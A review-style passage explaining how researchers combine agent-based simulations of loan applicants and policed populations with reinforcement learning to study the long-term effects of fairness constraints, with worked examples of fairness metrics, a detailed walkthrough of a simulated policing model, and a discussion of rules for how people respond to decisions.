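# Agent-based models in reinforcement learning loops for studying fairness-constrained automated decisions

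## Why fairness is studied with simulated populations

Lenders, police forces and employers use automated tools to help decide who gets a loan, where patrols go and which applicants to interview. These decisions change people's lives, and those changes affect the data used for the next round of decisions. To find out whether such a tool treats groups fairly over years, researchers simulate a population person by person and let a learning algorithm make decisions about it. They also impose a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic to stay equal, or nearly equal, across groups.

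A lender may refuse an applicant who has no credit record because the risk is hard to assess. Without a loan to repay, the applicant still has no record, and the next application looks just as risky. In *Becoming Credit Visible*, a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Brevoort and Kambara (2017) note that people have called this cycle a "Catch-22", but find that most Americans escape it, usually before they turn 25. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) put the share of US adults with no record at 2.7% in December 2020, about 7.0 million people. Another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. The cycle does trap some people, but many get out, so a simulation that trapped every refused applicant permanently would be wrong.

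In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and identified five ways a decision can affect later decisions. It may change who applies next time, as when refused people give up. It may change the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. It may change only their measured features, such as a credit score. It may change the outcome being predicted, as when charging a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. And it may change the data for retraining, because a lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans. Together these effects form the inner loop, in which decisions change people, who then supply the next data. Pagan and colleagues point out that such loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

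### Four measures of group fairness

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, compared with 40 in group B, and the rest would default. Only the lender's decisions for group B differ across the four tables below.

*Demographic parity* means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Here the lender approves 55 people in each.

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
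|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender can meet this standard by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This has happened here, since 10 of the 55 loans in group A go bad, compared with 30 of 55 in group B. They also object that a lender with perfect foresight would fail the standard, because it would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other.

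Their alternative, *equal opportunity*, requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups. This rate is the share of qualified people, here those who would repay, who receive the favourable decision. Below, it is 75% in each group (45 of 60, and 30 of 40).

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
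| A | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Equal opportunity does not limit loans to people who will default, and the lender approves a quarter of the defaulters in group A and a third of those in group B. *Error rate balance* removes this difference by requiring both groups to have the same false negative rate (the share of repayers the lender refuses) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters it approves). Under this rule, both rates are 25% in both groups in this example.

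| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 15 | 45 |

*Predictive parity* requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. If 45 of 55 approved applicants repay in group A and 27 of 33 in group B, the share is 82% in both.

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
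|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 27 | 13 | 6 | 54 |

The last two measures conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved it with an equation that holds inside any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group with the predicted outcome, PPV is the share of positive predictions that come true, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, their FPR and FNR cannot both be equal unless the tool makes no false positives. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, where a "positive" is the unfavourable label of high risk. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score came close to predictive parity (equal PPV) at most cut-offs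 but failed error rate balance (equal FPR and FNR) at all of them. Anyone who puts a fairness constraint on such a tool therefore has to choose which of these two criteria to relax.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind "oblivious" because an auditor can compute them using only each person's group, the decision made about them and their outcome. This makes them easy to check, but it also means they do not measure how the decision affects the person afterwards.

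The tables show how much this matters if we assume that a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by one point, a default lowers it by two, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The average score in group B then falls by 0.35 points under demographic parity and by 0.10 under equal opportunity, stays level under error rate balance, and rises by 0.15 under predictive parity. If a default lowers the score by only one point, the average instead rises by 0.10 under equal opportunity. We cannot tell from the counts in the tables which assumption is right.

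Liu and colleagues analyzed the general case in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model of two groups in a single round of lending. They showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline in a group's average score. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that this is surprising because researchers usually treat fairness criteria as constraints on a static prediction problem. A lending rule is performative, meaning that its deployment changes the population it is applied to, and a static problem doesn't account for that change.

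Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that a standard credit dataset is a snapshot under one acceptance rule, so it doesn't show how applicants would have responded to a different one. A live trial could show this, but measuring long-term harm to a protected group would mean deploying rules that the researcher expects to fail, which Palit and colleagues consider unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. Their argument rules out only the harmful arms of a trial, so simulations should still use whatever field evidence exists.

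Real lending data also suffer from selective labels, because the lender sees repayment only for people it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how this can mislead a lender that checks equal opportunity using only approved applicants. Every qualified person in that sample was approved, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero, regardless of whom the lender refuses. In a simulation, the researcher sets each person's chance of repaying and so can count the people the lender wrongly refused. Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for building small simulations of automated decisions, is based on a similar argument for looking beyond error rates.

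### Simulated people and a learner

An agent-based model simulates many individuals who each follow simple rules, and group-level patterns arise from their interaction. In the best-known example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, members of two groups occupy a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours can produce sharp segregation.

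Cruz Cortés and Ghosh (2019), in *A simulation based dynamic evaluation framework for system-wide algorithmic fairness*, prefer simulating individuals to solving simpler equations for group averages, because individuals can differ from one another and act on local, imperfect information. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate lending to applicants who drop out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fared. Researchers can also test counterfactuals by restarting a simulation with the same population and one setting changed. Quite different rules can generate the same pattern, and it takes outside evidence to tell them apart, so Cruz Cortés and Ghosh claim too much when they appeal to the idea that the simplest rules able to generate a pattern are its most probable causes.

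The other ingredient is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error. At each step the algorithm receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. It then gets a number, the *reward*, and the situation changes. Its *decision rule*, also called a policy, maps states to actions, and training shifts the rule towards actions that bring more reward over the whole run. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process: a list of states, actions and rewards, together with the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give the lending version. Income levels are the states, accepting and rejecting are the actions, and the bank's profit is the reward. The algorithm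 maximises the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. With γ at 0.9, a profit ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. A researcher who sets γ low has built a lender with little reason to care what becomes of its applicants.

Palit and colleagues develop the same scheme in more detail. In their simulator, Eutopia, the state contains the features, group and requested loan of everyone who applies in a given round, and the action is to approve or refuse each applicant. The reward is the interest if the borrower repays, the negative of the loan amount if the borrower defaults, and zero if the lender refuses. At 10% interest, a lender therefore profits on average only from applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds 10/11, about 91%. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier. Approvals encourage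 a group to keep applying, while a group that is steadily refused gradually stops, which leaves the lender with less data about it.

In an agent-based model, an "agent" is a simulated individual, such as a loan applicant or a police officer, but in reinforcement learning it is the algorithm that chooses actions. Cruz Cortés and Ghosh use the word in both senses in one paper, and a reader who misses the switch will misread the design. The terms *simulated person* and *learner* distinguish the two meanings.

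### Where the learner sits

Cruz Cortés and Ghosh distinguish a fair algorithm from a fair result. An algorithm can satisfy a chosen fairness statistic on the cases that reach it even if the process that selects those cases is badly skewed. Fairness in a population depends on the consequences of the whole procedure, so they want to apply the same measures to all of it.

Their proposal puts three mechanisms into the learner's environment. For street crime, the social mechanism covers everything in people's lives that bears on crime. The institutional mechanism consists of patrols, arrests and trials, and the AI mechanism is any tool that informs these, such as a crime forecast or a risk score. After the three interact for a while, a separate stage assesses the fairness of the result. The learner is a policy-maker that sees this assessment and adjusts the system. A shorter version, *An Invitation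 to System-Wide Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), keeps this structure. In their small experiment, the policy-maker sets how often simulated police return to places with a history of recorded crime.

This arrangement has two feedback loops. In the inner loop, patrols record crime where they go, and those records lead patrols to return to the same places. This loop runs without any policy-maker. In the outer loop, the policy-maker changes the system after seeing its results.

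Most later work places the learner inside the simulation. In the studies by Palit and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues, the learner is the decision tool, which approves or refuses applicants and uses the consequences to improve its decision rule.

| | Policy-maker as learner | Decision tool as learner |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Cruz Cortés and Ghosh | Palit and colleagues |
| One action | a setting for the whole system | approve or refuse each applicant |
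| Environment | people, institutions and the tool | people and their finances |
| Reward | fairness of the result | profit, adjusted for fairness |
| Loop in which it learns | outer | inner |

What a study can discover depends on whether the learner is the policy-maker or the tool. A policy-maker's possible actions can include withdrawing the tool or spending the money on something else. If the tool is the learner, the study can only find a better version of the tool. This worries Cruz Cortés and Ghosh, who regard some tools as harmful however fairly they operate. However, making the tool the learner has a practical advantage, because it receives a reward after every batch of decisions, whereas the policy-maker in the 2019 trial had to wait for a complete simulation run to learn the value of one setting.

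Such studies often include an outer loop without calling it one. Palit and colleagues do the policy-maker's job by hand when they train their lender under six combinations of fairness measure and constraint, compare the resulting populations, and recommend one combination.

### The order of work

According to Gohar and colleagues, studies of long-term fairness typically model how one domain changes, show that prolonged use of a biased rule causes unfairness in it, and then offer a fairer rule. To build such a study, the researcher first draws the system, deciding who makes decisions about whom, which feedback routes to include and where the learner sits. The researcher then writes the response rules, which specify how people change after a decision. In the credit-score example above, changing one number in such a rule turned a loss into a gain. Next, the researcher chooses the fairness constraint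 and the period over which it must hold, before training the learner and comparing the trained decision rule with simple alternatives, such as a lender that pursues profit alone. Last, the researcher varies the assumptions and compares the model with data because, as *FairSense* (2025) cautions, the validity of simulation results depends on how faithfully the model represents the environment.

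## A complete small example: simulated police, arrests and trials

Cruz Cortés and Ghosh built a small policing model to find out whether a court that treats all arrested people alike can still be part of a system that treats two groups very differently. The model has a population, rules for how people behave, a court that makes decisions, a measure of fairness and a learner.

### The grid and its rules

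The simulated people live on a grid with two regions. Group 1, which represents a minority that faces discrimination, lives in one region, and group 2, the majority, lives in the other. Only the police move between the regions.

The two groups behave identically. Each person commits a crime with probability 0.01 per step, and each arrested person reoffends with probability 0.4, whatever the court decides. Cruz Cortés and Ghosh support the assumption of equal crime rates by pointing to drug use, which they describe as similar across demographic groups. They support the fixed reoffending rate by citing studies in which prison sentences did not change the likelihood of rearrest. They chose a rate as high as 0.4 because it made the model settle faster, and it is not meant to be realistic.

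Officers don't discriminate either. They arrest everyone they catch committing a crime and never arrest an innocent person. The authors concede that this is unrealistic, given the evidence of racial bias among police, but it means prejudiced officers cannot cause any disparity in the results.

Only the officers' locations can differ. A share q0 of them starts in group 1's region, so q0 = 0.5 is an even split. Their later movements depend on the paper's *stigma field*, a number for each cell that starts at zero and rises when an arrest happens there. An officer follows this field with probability θ.

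Each time step runs in this order:

1. Every simulated person moves to a random neighbouring cell and then commits a crime with probability 0.01.
2. Each officer, with probability θ, moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest stigma.
3. The officer then turns in a random direction and walks one cell or, with probability 0.1, three cells.
4. The officer arrests anyone in a neighbouring cell who committed a crime during this step.
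5. Each arrest raises the stigma of its cell and, by a smaller amount, of the cells around it.
6. The court jails the arrested person with probability rc, and the person reoffends with probability 0.4.

The court's decision rule is a "random classifier", a weighted coin flip that ignores everything about the defendant. The paper justifies this by noting that real courts assign judges and defence lawyers at random, and that incarceration rates can differ dramatically depending on the assignment. On that reading, rc is the chance of drawing a strict judge or a bad lawyer.

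Officers catch only crimes near them, so the stigma field reflects where officers have been as well as where crimes occurred. None of the published rules lowers a cell's stigma, so an early cluster of arrests can attract officers for the rest of the run. This is the inner loop, and setting θ to 0 switches it off.

### Two scores for the same run

The example measures fairness by predictive parity and error rate balance, which Chouldechova showed to conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. A positive here is a jail sentence, so a false positive is a jailed person who would not have reoffended. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the defendant, the false positive rate among arrested people, FPR_A, equals rc. Their false negative rate, FNR_A, equals 1 − rc, and the predictive value, PPV_A, equals the reoffending rate of 0.4. All three are the same for every group, so the court satisfies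 both criteria at once.

The authors add up the deviations from equality in a single score, which is zero when the groups are equal on all three rates:

τA = |1 − PPV_A(G1)/PPV_A(G2)| + |1 − FPR_A(G1)/FPR_A(G2)| + |1 − FNR_A(G1)/FNR_A(G2)|

A second score, τP, has the same form but uses rates for the whole population. The population false positive rate is the share of *all* non-reoffenders in a group who go to jail. Only an arrested person can count as a reoffender in this model, so the share of reoffenders in group g is 0.4 times the group's probability of arrest, a(g). The predictive value and the false negative rate are the same as among arrested people, and putting all three into Chouldechova's equation gives

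FPR_P(g) = rc × 0.6 × a(g) / (1 − 0.4 × a(g))

which rises with the probability of arrest. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, the court jails half of the people it tries, and the probability of arrest is 0.20 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 200 | 50 |
| Jailed, would reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Jailed, would not reoffend | 60 | 15 |
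| Arrested non-reoffenders | 120 | 30 |
| All non-reoffenders | 920 | 980 |
| False positive rate among the arrested | 60/120 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| False positive rate in the population | 60/920 = 6.5% | 15/980 = 1.5% |

The court passes its own test, with τA at 0. In the population, though, a non-reoffender in group 1 is more than four times as likely to go to jail as one in group 2, and τP is about 3.3. The false positive term accounts for all of τP. Predictive value is 40% in both groups, and the false negative rate is 50% in both because every reoffender has already been through the court.

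Cruz Cortés and Ghosh trace the gap further back, to police presence. The probability of arrest is the probability of committing a crime multiplied by the probability that an officer catches it. Because crime rates are equal and officers arrest everyone they catch, arrest rates differ only because of where officers are present. In the example, 8% of group 1 and 2% of group 2 count as reoffenders, and an analyst with only these records could easily conclude that group 1 is more dangerous.

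Two features of τP are worth changing in any rebuilt version of the model. The first is that its value depends on which group is in the numerator. Swapping the labels in the example lowers the score from 3.3 to about 0.8, although the treatment of the two groups hasn't changed. Using the logarithm of the ratio would avoid this, because swapping the groups changes only its sign.

The probability of arrest also needs a time window. With a 0.01 chance of committing a crime at each step, a person who stays free commits about 50 crimes in 5,000 steps. If "arrested" means arrested at least once, almost everyone in both groups may have been arrested by the end of a long run, which would close the gap between the groups even if officers are still concentrated in one region. Measuring arrests per step would keep the gap visible.

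### What the runs showed

The first results average the two scores over 30 runs for several values of θ. As a run went on, τA approached zero, while τP showed a disparity that grew with θ. The two groups had nearly equal numbers of arrests at low θ, but at high θ the ratio between those numbers could become extreme and keep growing.

In the main experiment, they set q0 to 0.5 or 0.8 and θ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They scored each run at the last of its 5,000 steps and averaged the results over 60 runs. The score, 1 − FPR(G1)/FPR(G2), compares only the groups' false positive rates and is negative when group 1 is worse off. Among arrested people, it stayed close to zero in every setting.

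In the population, the results depended on where the officers started. When 80% of them started in group 1's region, the average score moved away from zero, against group 1, as soon as θ was above 0. When they were split evenly, the average stayed close to zero, but a considerable share of individual runs ended far from it.

This happens because the stigma field amplifies chance. Suppose officers in one region make a few more arrests early on by chance. The stigma there rises, officers who follow it stay nearby, and they make more arrests. When the regions start out even, each is equally likely to get this early lead, so the advantage cancels out over many runs but not within a single run. If half the runs ended with arrest probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 and the other half with the reverse, both groups would average 0.125, but no run would be fair. A real city goes through this process only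 once, so the spread of the results matters more than the average.

The 2019 version of the paper also reports how many runs count as "fair", meaning that the score is within 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 of zero, depending on the tolerance chosen. Most runs passed when the score was based on arrested people alone, unless the tolerance was very small. When it was based on the population, many runs that began with q0 at 0.8 failed even at large tolerances, but a large share of the runs with an even start passed, including at high θ.

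That last result is partly due to how the score is defined. At a tolerance of 1, a run passes if group 1's false positive rate is less than twice group 2's. There is no limit in the other direction, so a run would still count as fair if group 2's rate were ten times group 1's. With an even start, about half of the lopsided runs should go against group 2, and these pass automatically. The pass rates at tolerances of 1 and 2 therefore make the even start look fairer than it was.

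### The same gap outside the simulation

In both theory and real records, researchers have found the same gap between fairness among the people an institution processes and fairness in the whole population.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studied a two-stage hiring process in which a company chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. Under certain assumptions, the disparities from the two stages multiply. In the policing example, an arrest ratio of 4 and a sentencing ratio of 1 likewise give a jailing ratio of 4. One assumption is that fairness at the interview stage is measured among people who are qualified for the *job*. If a company checks only whether it treats people with good CVs equally, both stages can be fair and the result still unfair, because some people who could do the job never learned to write a good CV.

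Bower and colleagues add that a later stage may not be able to repair an unfair earlier one. In the policing example, the court could equalize the jailing rates by jailing 12.5% of arrested people from group 1 and 50% from group 2. That would nearly close the population gap, but the court would be openly sentencing the two groups by different standards, and τA would rise from 0 to 1.5. Changing the patrols avoids the need for different sentencing standards.

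*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) reached a harsher conclusion using a different standard, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. It showed that a pipeline of just two stages can be unfair to an arbitrary degree even if each stage meets the standard, and that naive auditing will miss the unfairness.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, considered an institution that adjusts its decision rule to satisfy equal opportunity but can check it only on people whom an earlier rule let through. They proved that, under certain conditions, the adjusted rule remains unfair to the group that the earlier rule disadvantaged.

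Their lending example shows why. If a bank has approved only the strongest applicants from one group, the borrowers in its records look better than that group's applicants as a whole. A cut-off that treats those borrowers fairly is then too high for everyone else in the group. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with data on all applicants. Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people on the street.

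Police records also contain only the encounters in which officers detained someone. If officers stop members of a minority on weaker grounds, the records will include many uneventful stops of that group, which lowers its rate of force per stop. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) reanalyses the New York data and concludes that analyses that ignore this selection can severely underestimate the risk of police force for minorities.

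Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the gap for four risk scores in current use. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to compare Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories. The Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points of the scale. This difference may understate the disparity, because if police are more likely to arrest Black people for a given crime, a white person with the same number of arrests has probably committed more crimes.

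Zilka and colleagues therefore estimated the unrecorded crimes. For each type of crime and each subgroup, they divided the number of arrests by the share of crimes that lead to arrest, which they took from national surveys of drug use and of crime victims. When they matched people on estimated offending, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. These figures depend on applying national arrest rates to one Texas county and on how the researchers distributed the unrecorded crimes among individuals, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

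The direction is easier to rely on because other work also finds that arrests record crime unevenly. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) shows that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. A tool can therefore look fair when researchers test it against rearrest but be unfair when they test it against reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS, the court risk score that Chouldechova studied, is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

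In the simulated court, the researcher knows who really reoffends. Suppose instead that an auditor could see only rearrests, and that police caught half of the repeat crimes in group 1's region but an eighth of those in group 2's. If 40% of the jailed people in each group really reoffended, 20% of those from group 1 would have a rearrest on record, compared with 5% from group 2. The auditor would conclude that the court was jailing too many harmless people from group 2, even though the gap came entirely from heavier surveillance of group 1.

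### The learner

In the last part of the study, a learner replaces the policy-maker and tries to find the fairest value of θ. The study models this as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *3.1 Multi-Armed Bandit Framework*, a set of lecture notes from George Washington University, describes this kind of problem as learning to act in a single state. The learner's choices never change the situation in which it chooses next.

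Each trial works as follows. The learner picks one of the five values of θ, and a new simulation with q0 at 0.5 runs for 3,000 steps. The reward is 1 if the population score, 1 − FPR_P(G1)/FPR_P(G2), is within 0.5 of zero, and 0 otherwise. The learner then updates its average reward for that value of θ:

new average = old average + (reward − old average)/n

where n is the number of times it has tried the value. If a value has passed three trials out of four, its average is 0.75, and another pass raises it to 0.80.

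The learner chooses the next value with an *ε-greedy* rule, with ε set to 0.1. Nine times in ten it picks the value with the highest average so far, and otherwise it picks at random. The random picks stop it from settling too early on a value that did well by chance.

The 2020 paper describes a pass as a score that "does not exceed" 0.5, while the 2019 version uses the score's absolute value. The difference matters to anyone copying the reward, because scores are negative when police concentrate on group 1, and without the absolute value all those runs would pass.

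The learner settled on θ = 0, at which officers ignore the stigma field and patrol at random. The paper reports similar results for other values of q0. It shows the learner's progress over 30 runs. If that means 30 trials in total, an ε of 0.1 allows only about three random picks among five values, which is little evidence for ranking them. θ = 0 is still clearly the best value, because the earlier experiments had already shown that disparities grow with θ, and the paper acknowledges that the best value was easy to find without a learner.

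### How much the result can support

The court in this model does not learn, and the coin flip guarantees its fairness among arrested people. A real risk score uses a person's arrest history, and people in a heavily patrolled region are arrested more often. Such a score would probably rate group 1's defendants as riskier, adding a disparity at trial to the one created by the patrols. The model may therefore understate the problem it was built to demonstrate.

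There is also no fairness constraint in the usual sense. A constraint limits the pursuit of some other goal, such as a lender's profit, and this learner has no goal besides fairness. Later simulations include both kinds of goal. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes environments in which learners pursue rewards such as profit but incur a penalty for disparities between groups.

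The reward here does not include catching criminals. A police force that made very few arrests, spread evenly over the two regions, would earn it in full. Other studies leave out fairness instead. For example, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes patrol learners that earn rewards for being where crime happens, with no term for fairness.

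Adding a reward for arrests would probably not change the answer in this model. People wander at random and offend at the same rate everywhere, so past arrests don't help predict where the next crime will happen. Officers who follow the stigma field therefore catch no more offenders than officers who patrol at random, and may catch fewer because they crowd into the same cells. Random patrols are also the fairest choice, so the two goals would conflict only if a researcher made crime more common in some places than in others.

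The simulation also resets before every bandit trial. Officers always start with an empty stigma field, whereas a real police force that changes its patrols already has years of arrest records. Cruz Cortés and Ghosh ask what would happen if officers patrolled under one value of θ for a while and then switched to another. A bandit is unsuitable for this question because the best choice would depend on the stigma already built up, which the learner would need to observe as a state.

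The paper answers most of these objections by saying that its model is deliberately simple. It aims to show how others could use such simulations, and it lists extensions, including more realistic personal characteristics, other classifiers, and social workers who compete with police for resources. This is a good defence of its main claim, that a system can be unfair even if its officers are unprejudiced, its groups equally law-abiding and its court even-handed, because one clear example is enough to establish that. It is a weaker defence of random patrols as a policy, and the paper recommends them only for "the system we study", where ignoring past arrests has no disadvantage.

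## Writing the rules by which people respond to decisions

In the policing model, the court's decisions do not affect whether people reoffend. Studies of lending and hiring usually let decisions change people, so they need a rule for how people respond. Researchers often have little data for this rule, yet it can determine whether a fairness constraint appears to help or harm.

### What the modeller has to decide

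Every simulated person carries some information from one round to the next, such as a credit score, wealth, a job-seeker's skills or a list of neighbours. The response rule determines what this information must include. If people give up after two refusals in a row, for example, each must carry the result of their last application.

Many models give each person both a visible score and a hidden qualification, such as the ability to repay. The modeller then has to specify which of them a decision changes. A refused applicant who pays off debts becomes a safer borrower, but one who opens extra credit lines may get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. If a model uses one number for both, gaming the score is indistinguishable from becoming a safer borrower.

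The modeller also decides whether people learn from others and whether they can leave. Omitting an exit means assuming that people keep coming back to a tool that treats them badly. If the model includes an exit, the modeller must also decide whether to count the people who left when measuring fairness. The four rules in this section differ on these choices.

| Response rule | What passes to the next round | What a decision changes | Do people learn from others? | Can they leave? |
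|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | each person's features | features | yes, by copying | no |
| Opting out | features, last decision, neighbours | features and participation | yes, from neighbours' results | yes |
| Changing qualification | share of each group that is qualified | qualification | no | no |
| Reinforcement | minority share of applicants | who applies next | only through the pool as a whole | only as a group |

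### Individuals or group averages

The last two rules in the table don't need simulated individuals. Equations for group averages are enough when there are many people, those in the same group with the same qualification are interchangeable, and people affect one another only through the averages. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of being qualified next round. The qualified share will usually be within about three percentage points of 50%, so simulating each person adds almost nothing. With only 20 people, the share could easily differ from 50% by 20 points.

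Individual-level simulation is worth the effort when one of those conditions fails. In a social network, two applicants with identical finances may behave differently because their friends had different luck. People may also vary in ways that an average hides, as when a few applicants can improve easily and most can't. And random differences can grow over time, as differences in early arrests did in the policing model.

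Many studies described as simulations of fairness are group-level models. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, write that their model can describe either one random individual or a population average, and they track the share of each group that is qualified. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, do draw about 400 random applicants in each round, but they carry over only the expected minority share of the next pool. Working at the group level lets both teams prove theorems about the long run, whereas researchers using an agent-based model can usually only run it repeatedly.

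### Imitating people who did better

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, based their rule on social learning theory, which holds that people copy others whom they see rewarded. Each simulated person looks through the dataset for a role model and works out the utility of copying that person's features:

utility = [h(x′) − h(x)] − effort

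Here x is the person's current set of features, x′ is the role model's, and h is the tool's prediction, such as a student's expected grade. For features where more is better, such as hours of study, the effort is

effort = c + (1/K) × Σ max{0, Q(x′ₖ) − Q(xₖ)}

where K is the number of features, c is a minimum effort that may differ by group, and Q is the rank of a value within the person's *own group*, from 0 to 1. The person picks the role model with the highest utility and takes on that person's features if the utility is positive. Otherwise nothing changes.

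Because effort depends on rank within the group, the same change can take more effort for one person than for another. Suppose two students each study two hours a week and consider copying someone who studies five. In the first student's group, this means moving from the 30th percentile to the 60th, an effort of 0.30. In the second student's group, where long hours are rarer, it means moving from the 50th to the 95th, an effort of 0.45. With study time as the only feature, c set to zero and a reward of 0.40, only the first student will copy the role model.

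However, the formula measures effort by how many members of the group a person overtakes, so moving from the 96th percentile to the 99th counts as only a tenth of the effort of moving from the 30th to the 60th. Most top students would say this understates how hard it is to improve near the top.

Heidari and colleagues applied the rule once to data on school students, using a tool that predicts grades, and measured how far apart male and female students' features were before and after. They then trained the tool under fairness constraints of increasing strength. A weak constraint could greatly reduce clustering, meaning how close together female students sat in the space of features, but a stronger one could leave the population more clustered than it was at the start. Evenness, another measure of segregation, hardly changed.

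Heidari and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A constraint gives some members of the disadvantaged group a better prediction without any effort, so they have less reason to improve. But these people also become role models for the rest of the group. Which effect is stronger depends on the data, and they say that only a simulation can determine this for a given dataset. They don't present the rule as an accurate picture of behaviour, and they call for experiments with human subjects to test it.

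### Opting out

In the imitation model everyone stays to be judged again. Dankloff and colleagues let loan applicants leave. Each simulated person has ten neighbours in a fixed network, eight from their own group and two from the other. After every round, applicants compare the refusal rates among the neighbours who are still applying. A peer signal, O, equals 1 if the rate is higher in their own group and 0 if it isn't. An applicant perceives unfairness in round t if

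the bank refused them in round t, and either (a) they would have repaid and the bank also refused them in round t − 1, or (b) O = 1.

Applicants stop applying if they perceive unfairness, or if the bank refuses them and they would have defaulted. A refused applicant therefore stays only if they would have repaid, they weren't also refused in the previous round, and their neighbours' results look equal across groups or better for their own group.

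The peer signal is very noisy because two neighbours from the other group are too few to estimate that group's refusal rate. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of each group at random. The chance that it approves both of these neighbours is 49%, and then a single refusal among the other eight is enough to set O to 1. When the less likely combinations are included, about 49% of applicants would see a signal of discrimination even though the bank treats the groups identically. The rule also sets a group's refusal rate to zero when none of its members remain among the neighbours, so the signal becomes easier to trigger as people leave. A rebuilt version could use more neighbours from the other group or require a minimum difference between the rates.

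The applicants who remain also change. Their features X follow

- X + b + λθ after a loan that they repay,
- X + b − λθ after a loan on which they default,
- X + b after a refusal,

where θ holds model weights, λ is 0.5, and b is a steady drift of 0.2 per step for the protected group and 1.0 for the other. Over the four updates in a five-step run, the drift alone moves the groups 3.2 units further apart, whatever the bank decides. Some of the long-term unfairness in this simulation is therefore an assumption, and only the differences between lending rules tell us about the rules.

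Those differences are large. With no fairness constraint, 70.5% of applicants remained at the second step and 15% at the fifth, while the gap between the groups' retention rates fell from 26.6 percentage points to 14.0. Because the groups begin at about equal size, these figures imply that 57% of the protected group and 84% of the other group remained at the second step, compared with 8% and 22% at the fifth. So although the gap narrowed, members of the protected group went from being about two-thirds as likely to remain as members of the other group to about a third as likely.

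These departures also lowered the bank's measured long-term unfairness, compared with a version of the simulation where nobody could leave, because the people it had treated worst no longer counted. Dankloff and colleagues call this survivorship bias. Under demographic parity, the unprotected group left faster instead, and the unfairness score ended at 0.610, against 0.244 with no constraint. The lowest score, 0.053, came from a constraint that required an applicant's chance of approval at a future step to stay the same if their group were different.

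*Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) provides some evidence on whether people leave for these reasons. In its experiment, 809 people played small business owners who could apply for a loan in up to ten rounds. Each application cost 50 coins and each approval paid 100, and players could quit at any point after the first round. In one version, the bank approved 70% of applicants with high credit scores and 30% of those with low scores, regardless of group. In the other, it approved 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers in the red group, but only 50% and 20% in the blue group.

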